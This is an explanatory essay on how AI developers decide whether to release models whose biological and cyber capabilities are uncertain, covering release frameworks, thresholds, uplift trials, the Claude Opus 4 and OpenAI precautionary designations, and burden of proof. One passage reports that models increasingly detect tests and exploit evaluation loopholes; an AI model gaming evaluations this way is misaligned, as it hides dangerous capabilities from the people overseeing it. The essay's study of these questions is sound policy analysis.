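# Releasing an AI model when its dangerous capabilities are uncertain

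## How release decisions are made, and where the evidence runs out

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run essential services. Many leading developers have published a policy, called a release framework, that links the test results to safeguards and to the decision to release. The framework sets thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or no release. These rules are fairly simple to apply when all the tests agree, but much harder when a quick test suggests danger and the slower experiments with human participants are missing or inconclusive. People who agree on the facts of such a case can still disagree about what the developer should do.

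Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first release framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and only seven included plans for proper elicitation (the effort made to get a model's best performance in a test). California's Senate Bill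 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

### From threat model to decision

A framework begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and which of those gaps the model might fill. Companies base their thresholds on this threat model. In biology, they have largely settled on the same threshold, which is whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with the other resources they have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared the thresholds of the Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found only slight variations.

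Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Both thresholds describe what a model can do rather than the likelihood of a disaster, which is what everyone ultimately cares about. The Frontier Model Forum defends this choice as a compromise. A threshold stated as a probability of harm would measure the right thing, but nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is easier to estimate than the probability of harm and a better guide to danger than computing power. The Forum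 acknowledges that a capability threshold can overstate the added risk, because an attacker with a very helpful model still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The word "significantly" also has no agreed meaning, so each developer has to define it.

The developer then tests the model and judges what the results mean together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provides an example. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and the reasons for releasing it. Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.) The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated tests made up of long virology tasks. Anthropic had decided beforehand that any score above 0.80 would be notable. A preset score of this kind is an alert line for one test. It is easy to confuse with the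 threshold, which concerns what people could do in the world with the model's help and which no test score can settle alone. Anthropic considered both results alongside its other evidence, concluded that the model might be over CB-1, and handled it as though it were. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, because the model had few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

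The safeguards depend on this judgment. For CB-1 they include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous exchanges as they happen), checks on who may use the model without those classifiers, rewards for reporting ways around them, and security against theft of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on industry practice, describes companies that separate the people who run the tests from those who then decide whether to release the model, so that product deadlines do not put direct pressure on the testers.

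### Four kinds of evidence

General benchmarks measure broad abilities, such as coding or reasoning, rather than any one danger. Developers run them on every model anyway, and use the results to guess which models deserve a closer look. Automated tests measure specific dangerous capabilities. The model answers virology questions or works through a long design task, and software scores the result. No human participant uses the model in these tests.

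In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. Anthropic has its experts score this help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2, which Anthropic defines as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighboring fields.

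An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing who was in which group. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

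The trial's result was surprising given the models' test scores. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties (METR, 2026). The trial had weaknesses, and too few participants finished to rule out a real effect. But the contrast between its result and the test scores explains why developers want trials, and why a high score on an automated test doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous.

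| Kind of evidence | Typical time | Main cost | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Days | Computing | Distant: measures no particular danger |
| Automated test | Days | Expert time to write and check the tasks | Nearer, but nobody has to act on the answers |
| Expert red teaming | Days to a couple of weeks | Scarce specialists | Nearer again, though experts mostly judge plans |
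| Uplift trial | Weeks to months | Participants, staff, sometimes a laboratory | Nearest, with harmless stand-ins for the weapon |

The times for benchmarks, automated tests and red teaming come from the Frontier Model Forum's estimates for the kinds of assessment that use them. A trial can take months even without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study done entirely on computers, in which the ten participants without a science background worked through their written tasks over two months.

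### Why evidence is missing on release day

As the table shows, the evidence closest to real harm takes the longest to arrive. Hong and colleagues' trial ran from late June to late August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial ended. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive it, or longer if they find something worrying. A developer can start a trial on an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did for much of its human testing of Mythos 5.1, but it then has to argue that later training changed nothing important. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, that testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes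 mistakes and misjudgments more likely.

Specialists are scarce, and they do not always agree. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it a zero.

Some evidence can't be collected, because no one can lawfully or ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether they succeed. Trials instead use harmless substitutes and break the work into separate tasks. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study never had to combine their tasks into one project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Such trials can overstate or understate the risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that giving people a goal and an equipped laboratory removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. An eight-week trial with beginners, however, may understate what a patient and practiced user could do.

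Developers also choose not to run some trials. Anthropic says that it may omit uplift trials and other high-effort work for models that "do not push the frontier", since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This could cover Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic judged did not advance the company's capability frontier. The reasoning is sensible up to a point, and laboratory trials are too expensive to repeat for every minor release. But it means that developers rely on cheaper evidence, such as general benchmarks, to decide whether to run a trial. If general benchmarks are a poor guide to dangerous capability, developers may choose the wrong models for trials.

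Even completed tests are becoming harder to trust. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: if they act early, they risk entrenching measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed. A developer faces a similar dilemma on a smaller scale when its model is finished and its launch date is set but a trial is still under way.

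### A hypothetical model

Suppose a developer has just finished training Model H, which leads the general benchmarks. It scores 0.82 on an automated biology test with an alert line of 0.80. An eight-week uplift trial is in its third week, and the investigators will not compare the two groups until it ends, so nobody at the company knows the results so far. The relevant threshold resembles CB-1, which concerns significant help for people with basic training. The company wants to release the model next week.

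What should it do? Arguments about cases like this tend to run four questions together:

- Has Model H crossed the threshold?
- Which safeguards should it have?
- Should the company release it now?
- Who has to prove what, and to whom?

Whether the model crosses the threshold is the only purely factual question, and it may have no answer by next week. The other questions can be settled without it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one such release). Precautionary treatment means applying a threshold's safeguards without having concluded that the model crosses it. A developer that has done this has less reason to pursue the factual question, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold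 when the matching safeguards are already in place. A developer can also restrict a model that it has found to be below a threshold. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted its use in advanced biology research.

Developers can also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the company offered the public a model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and invited organizations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for a version of the same underlying model with looser safeguards. A developer might also give Model H to a few trusted partners while the trial is running.

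### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The law has long separated the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is lacking, from the standard of proof, which determines how much evidence is enough. Criminal and civil courts generally put the burden on the side that brings the case. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that the claim is more likely true than not.

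The same unfinished trial of Model H can lead to different release decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, the unfinished trial counts against release without extra safeguards, but if the burden is on those who want restrictions, the model can be released without them.

The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden, though people argue about it less. Under a light standard, the developer might rule out the danger (show with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold) with a few days of red teaming in which specialists found little of use. A strict standard might require the finished trial, or evidence that no lawful trial could supply. If the developer bears the burden under a standard that strict, every strong model has to be treated as dangerous.

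In practice, developers often leave the standard vague. The Frontier Model Forum admits that it remains unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether the developer set those criteria in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the latest Claude models had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have led Anthropic to conclude that they had.

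Four views compete over what the developer of Model H should do:

- Danger must be ruled out: the developer applies the threshold's safeguards, or holds the model back, until it has shown that the model is below the threshold, which extends the promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.
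- Danger must be shown: the developer may release the model without the threshold's safeguards unless there is good evidence that the model has crossed it.
- Partial evidence should trigger partial safeguards: a warning such as Model H's 0.82 calls for some added protection at once, and for more or less of it as further results come in.
- Overall risk should be weighed against benefits and rivals: the developer asks how much danger the release would add to what other available models already pose (its marginal risk) and what the world would gain from it, a way of thinking closer to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which relies on broad risk reports and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

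## The view that danger must be ruled out

On this view, the developer of Model H has the burden of proof, so the unfinished trial counts against releasing the model without the threshold's safeguards. Supporters think the developer should bear the consequences of not knowing whether the model is dangerous. They can hold this view without thinking that it probably is.

One reason is that the developer controls the evidence. It decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation, when to start an uplift trial, and what outsiders see. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They note that companies arguably have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Outside testers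 often have no access to a new model before its release. If critics had to prove the danger, they would need evidence that only the company can produce, and the company would benefit from not producing it. If the developer has the burden of proof instead, a company that wants to release Model H without extra safeguards has a reason to finish the trial and to start the next one sooner.

Some of the possible harms are also permanent. If a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary, a company can switch it off, having only inconvenienced some legitimate users. But it can't undo an epidemic, or take instructions away from someone who has already copied them. Similarly, one of the five conditions OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets for the dangers it tracks most closely is that the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

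Finally, an unfinished test has no result, so it can't be evidence that a model is safe. If missing results counted in a model's favor, a developer could make the model look safer by testing it less. Even a completed test tends to understate what a model can do, because it shows only what the testers managed to get out of it. Attackers may have more time, or better methods invented after the test. For this reason OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities in real use.

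### Anthropic's rule, step by step

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned this view into a procedure. Version 3 has since replaced it, but version 2 remains the most explicit rule of its kind. Its last edition, version 2.2, took effect in May 2025 and had two weapons thresholds. The lower, CBRN-3, closely resembles CB-1 but also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. A model below CBRN-3 needed only Anthropic's baseline safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while one at CBRN-3 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers.

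Anthropic began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if automated tests showed an improvement equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had built up. If neither was true, Anthropic did no further testing and in effect applied the earlier model's result to the new one.

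A notably more capable model went through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if outsiders improved it after release with widely available methods (though not if those methods advanced surprisingly fast). This took four things:

- A compelling case that Anthropic had identified the most likely and consequential ways of misusing the model, and that it had left no substantial risk untested.
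- Tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, along with an explanation of the results and a check that they did not come from a fault in the test.
- Proof of serious elicitation. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to have tried and failed to get sufficiently useful help, including from versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might bypass that training or steal the model.
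- An informal forecast of whether further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of testing.

Staff then wrote a report that, in the policy's words, "makes an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". This meant the report had to give positive reasons to believe that the model lacked the capability. Tests that found nothing alarming were not enough, because weak tests would give the same result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. If they chose to release the model, they had to share the decision and the report with the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

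If the case failed, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need stronger ones. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

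Anthropic also had to show that its safeguards worked. This included showing through red teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help, and showing that it could find and fix any weakness quickly. If it could not show this, it would restrict the model's release. The developer therefore has the burden of proof both when it claims that a model is safe without safeguards and when it claims that the safeguards work.

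### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence closest to real harm came from a small uplift trial. Participants in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. The trial tested planning and required no laboratory work.

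The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. From its threat analysis, Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that threshold to rule out CBRN-3.

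That was a reasonable reading of a small trial. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9. However, every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4's help, contained critical failures.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days red teaming Opus 4. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

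Anthropic used two thresholds for its automated long virology tasks, one for ruling a dangerous capability out and a higher one for ruling it in. Opus 4 scored above the higher threshold on one task and between the two on the other.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial (ratio to control group) | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
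| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Some of the other tests were no longer informative. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, so a high score no longer separated worrying models from others. Both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions in the table, but Anthropic put little trust in this result because the human grading was unreliable.

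Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was over the CBRN-3 threshold but could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

Anthropic did rule out CBRN-4. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help experts devise new biological threats, and found it unlikely to do so to a substantially concerning degree. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on questions meant to test creative biology, close to Sonnet 3.7's 0.41, and clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on CBRN-3. Anthropic treated the creative biology score as a weak signal because it had no human scores for comparison, and it found that models could do well on some of the computational tasks by looking up published answers.

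The new safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably get around a model's defenses). It could exempt vetted organizations from some of the blocking. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including requiring two people to authorize access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

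The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 earlier in 2025, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to get practice in running them. This preparation made the precaution much easier to take. A company that reaches the same conclusion about a finished model but has not built the classifiers has to delay the release.

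### Why Sonnet 4 kept the baseline safeguards

Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 differently because its results were closer to those of Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed ASL-3. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was 1.70, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte's specialists found that it performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it with ASL-2 safeguards.

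The conclusion seems plausible, but Anthropic reached it by a more lenient standard than the rule might suggest. Sonnet 4 scored above 0.50 on both long virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's method called for additional evaluation. The uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Sonnet 4 therefore went without the safeguards even though it did not meet the rule-out threshold on either virology task, while Opus 4 got them despite a trial result on the acceptable side of the threshold. Anthropic weighed all the evidence in each case, and outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the thresholds alone.

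### Did the tests support the decision?

Ho and Berg examined the Opus 4 decision a few weeks after the release and concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the actual work of developing a weapon. By mid-2025, models had near-perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks.

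The private tests were also hard to assess, in their case because companies published so little about them. Ho and Berg pointed out that the control group in Anthropic's uplift trial scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift, the threshold for significant added risk, would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not state whether scores could go above 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached that threshold. That would be a serious flaw for someone trying to show danger, but it matters less for ruling danger out, which depends on the lower threshold of 2.8. Anthropic did not explain where that number came from either.

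Skeptics also objected that making a virus takes laboratory skills that people learn by doing, and expensive equipment that is hard to acquire unnoticed. The tests did not address these objections, since a written plan is little evidence of either. Ho and Berg thought the skeptics might be overstating the importance of hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. They expected that only physical trials would settle the matter, and perhaps not completely.

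Despite all this, the reviewers judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying the safeguards. The tests provided limited evidence, but it was enough to show that the danger was plausible. This is a good argument if the developer has the burden of proving that a model is safe. If Anthropic had instead needed to show that Opus 4 was dangerous before restricting it, the same review would count against the decision, since it found no strong evidence of danger. The verdict therefore can't persuade someone who rejects the idea that developers have this burden.

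The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published nine months later, found no clear benefit to beginners from models of about the same period. This suggests the danger may have been smaller than the test scores implied. But Anthropic did not have that result in May 2025, and a precaution can be right on the evidence available even if there later turns out to have been no danger.

Ho and Berg's comparison of companies shows a weakness in making this rule voluntary. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran such tests. If developers had to rule out danger, a company with no tests would have to treat its strongest models as dangerous. In practice, Anthropic tested the most and was the one that adopted extra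 safeguards.

### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI has acted on a similar principle, though its rule is not quite the same. Its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of danger. In biology, a model counts as High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm.

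The framework is less definite about models whose status is uncertain. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The closest thing to a precautionary rule is OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards for any model that "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". This is weaker than Anthropic's rule because it applies when a model seems likely to cross the threshold, rather than whenever the company can't show that the model is below it, and because it commits OpenAI only to start work on the safeguards.

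In practice OpenAI has gone further than this. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acted anyway because its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High. Each new model had improved only slightly on the last, but a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold without any single one looking decisive. This argument for the view applies well beyond OpenAI, since any developer that waits for a release that is clearly more dangerous than its predecessor may never find one.

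The test results were as mixed as those for Opus 4, and they did not include an uplift trial. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on questions about correcting laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced person by months.

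OpenAI's staff defended the decision in terms close to this view. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2025), accepted that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that flagged suspicious ones for expert review. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for using the High label without definitive evidence of risk. *ChatGPT Agent*, on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that outsiders would have had no real way to check.

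The following month OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology and explained why in almost the same words. This had become routine by February 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described that programming model as High in biology "like other recent models".

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company explained this decision more clearly. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding serious security flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It set a test with an alert line for each skill. OpenAI considered success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High, because the tests left out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as active defenders. A model that failed any of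 the tests was therefore below the threshold, but one that passed them all might still be below it.

OpenAI had placed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards. The change in capability may have been modest. On the test involving flaws in web applications, which OpenAI associates with consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. The safeguards included monitors that, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, rerouted high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

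Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. But the company's public statements sometimes left out the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule this out. The difference is important because a list of High models is much better evidence of how cautious OpenAI has been than of what its models can do.

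### Proving a negative

The main objection to this view is that nobody can prove a model poses no danger. Testers can show that a model helped someone with a dangerous task, but however many times it fails, a better prompt or a more patient user might have succeeded. Anthropic's policy even required a compelling case that no untested form of misuse carried substantial risk, and nobody can list every way to misuse a system that will answer questions on almost anything. If developers must prove that there is no danger, the objection goes, no capable model will ever pass, whatever its test results.

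Supporters of this view reply that a rule can require confidence instead of proof. Anthropic's rule required the company to judge whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, and to have "strong evidence" that it lacked the skills. Testers can often gain this confidence by checking whether a model lacks an ability that the danger requires. If an attack takes three skills and a model clearly lacks one, the model is below the threshold however good it is at the other two. OpenAI used this reasoning to rule out High for GPT-5.2-Codex. Anthropic applied it to the danger that models might automate AI research. It would consider a model below that threshold if the model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

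This method works only while models still fail the easier tests. By May 2025, for example, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had both passed one of Anthropic's tests of shorter software tasks, and the company stopped using it to rule anything out. The developer then needs harder tests and human trials, and trials need many participants to give much confidence. If ten people attempt a task with a model's help and all of them fail, the trial rules out only success rates above 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at a true rate of 26%, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 people, all of them failing. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group, so the critical failures in all of their plans were less reassuring than they sound.

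The reply answers the claim that ruling out danger is impossible, but the objection still has some force. Developers of the most capable models will often be unable to rule out danger with the evidence they can gather, and precautionary treatment will become normal for those models, as it has for OpenAI's models in biology. A supporter of the view can accept this, because routinely giving the strongest models strong safeguards may be the right policy while the science is poor.

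Supporters of this view would find it harder to accept a level of confidence that the developer never specifies. Without a stated level, a company could ask for a lot of evidence when its safeguards are ready and less when they are not. There is no sign that Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4, but its published thresholds would not have prevented it. Under this view, developers need to state, before they test a model, which results would be enough to clear it.

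### When the developer may release and when it must wait

In most of the cases so far, requiring developers to rule out danger has led to a release with more protection rather than stopping it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the threshold. It could also release one that might be above the threshold, provided that the safeguards worked and the model was far enough below the next threshold. Similarly, the company behind Model H may release it next week, without waiting for the trial, if it has working safeguards for CB-1 and has ruled out CB-2. If the trial is large enough to be informative and shows little benefit to novices, the company can then reconsider the safeguards.

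The company has to wait if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or using a less capable model for one subject, but only if they gave as much assurance as the full safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it discovered the problem after release and had no adequate temporary measure, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

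A developer must also wait when it can't rule out that its model has reached the next threshold and doesn't yet know which safeguards that threshold requires. In May 2025 Anthropic had not yet specified its ASL-4 safeguards, so it could release Opus 4 only because it had ruled out that the model had reached the CBRN-4 threshold. It did so on the more limited of its two bodies of evidence.

Publishing a model's weights is another hard case, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that passing the required red teaming might be impossible under those conditions. Under this view, a developer that releases its models this way has almost no option except to show that the model is below the threshold or keep the weights private.

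Waiting to release a model can also involve restricting work on it inside the company, as OpenAI did with Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A Critical model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involvement. Without waiting for a firm conclusion, OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements.

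Further testing then confirmed the concern. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model was Critical and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first. This is the best example so far in favor of the view, because if OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker security.

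A strict supporter of this view would still have objections. The 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the pause in August covered only the work that fell short of the new controls. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI alone decided that four weeks of work had made Astra safe enough to release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. Under this view, OpenAI must also show that its classifiers and monitors can handle the rest.

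## The view that danger must be shown

On this view, a developer should count a threshold as crossed only when it has good evidence that its model has the dangerous ability. An unfinished trial is no evidence either way, and one high test score is rarely enough. The company behind Model H could therefore release it next week with its ordinary safeguards, finish the trial, and add the CB-1 safeguards later if beginners did much better with the model's help.

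People can hold this view without trusting AI companies or believing that their models are safe, and they can still demand extensive testing. They object to treating a failure to rule out a dangerous capability as a finding that the model has it. OpenAI's chief executive made this slip when announcing GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Why a high score is not enough

Testers have to measure stand-ins for harm, such as the quality of a written plan or a design made on a computer, and the score can rise without the danger rising. Anthropic intends to retire one of its automated biology tests for this reason. The grading software can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not, and the company increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. The trial by Hong and colleagues also supports this concern, since beginners gained no clear benefit from models with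 excellent test scores. Anthropic has seen this gap most clearly in software engineering, where models do worse at real work than their test results suggest, and it believes the same is true of biological research.

A threshold also loses its meaning if any high score crosses it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is for models that could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. In one of the automated tests for it, a model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will still assemble properly, and it passes the alert line if it beats a specialist protein model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that every Claude model it had tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward had done so. If that alert line had been the threshold, Anthropic would have had to declare that all these models could replace some of the world's leading specialists. Its staff could not have used the threshold to identify the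 model that warranted concern.

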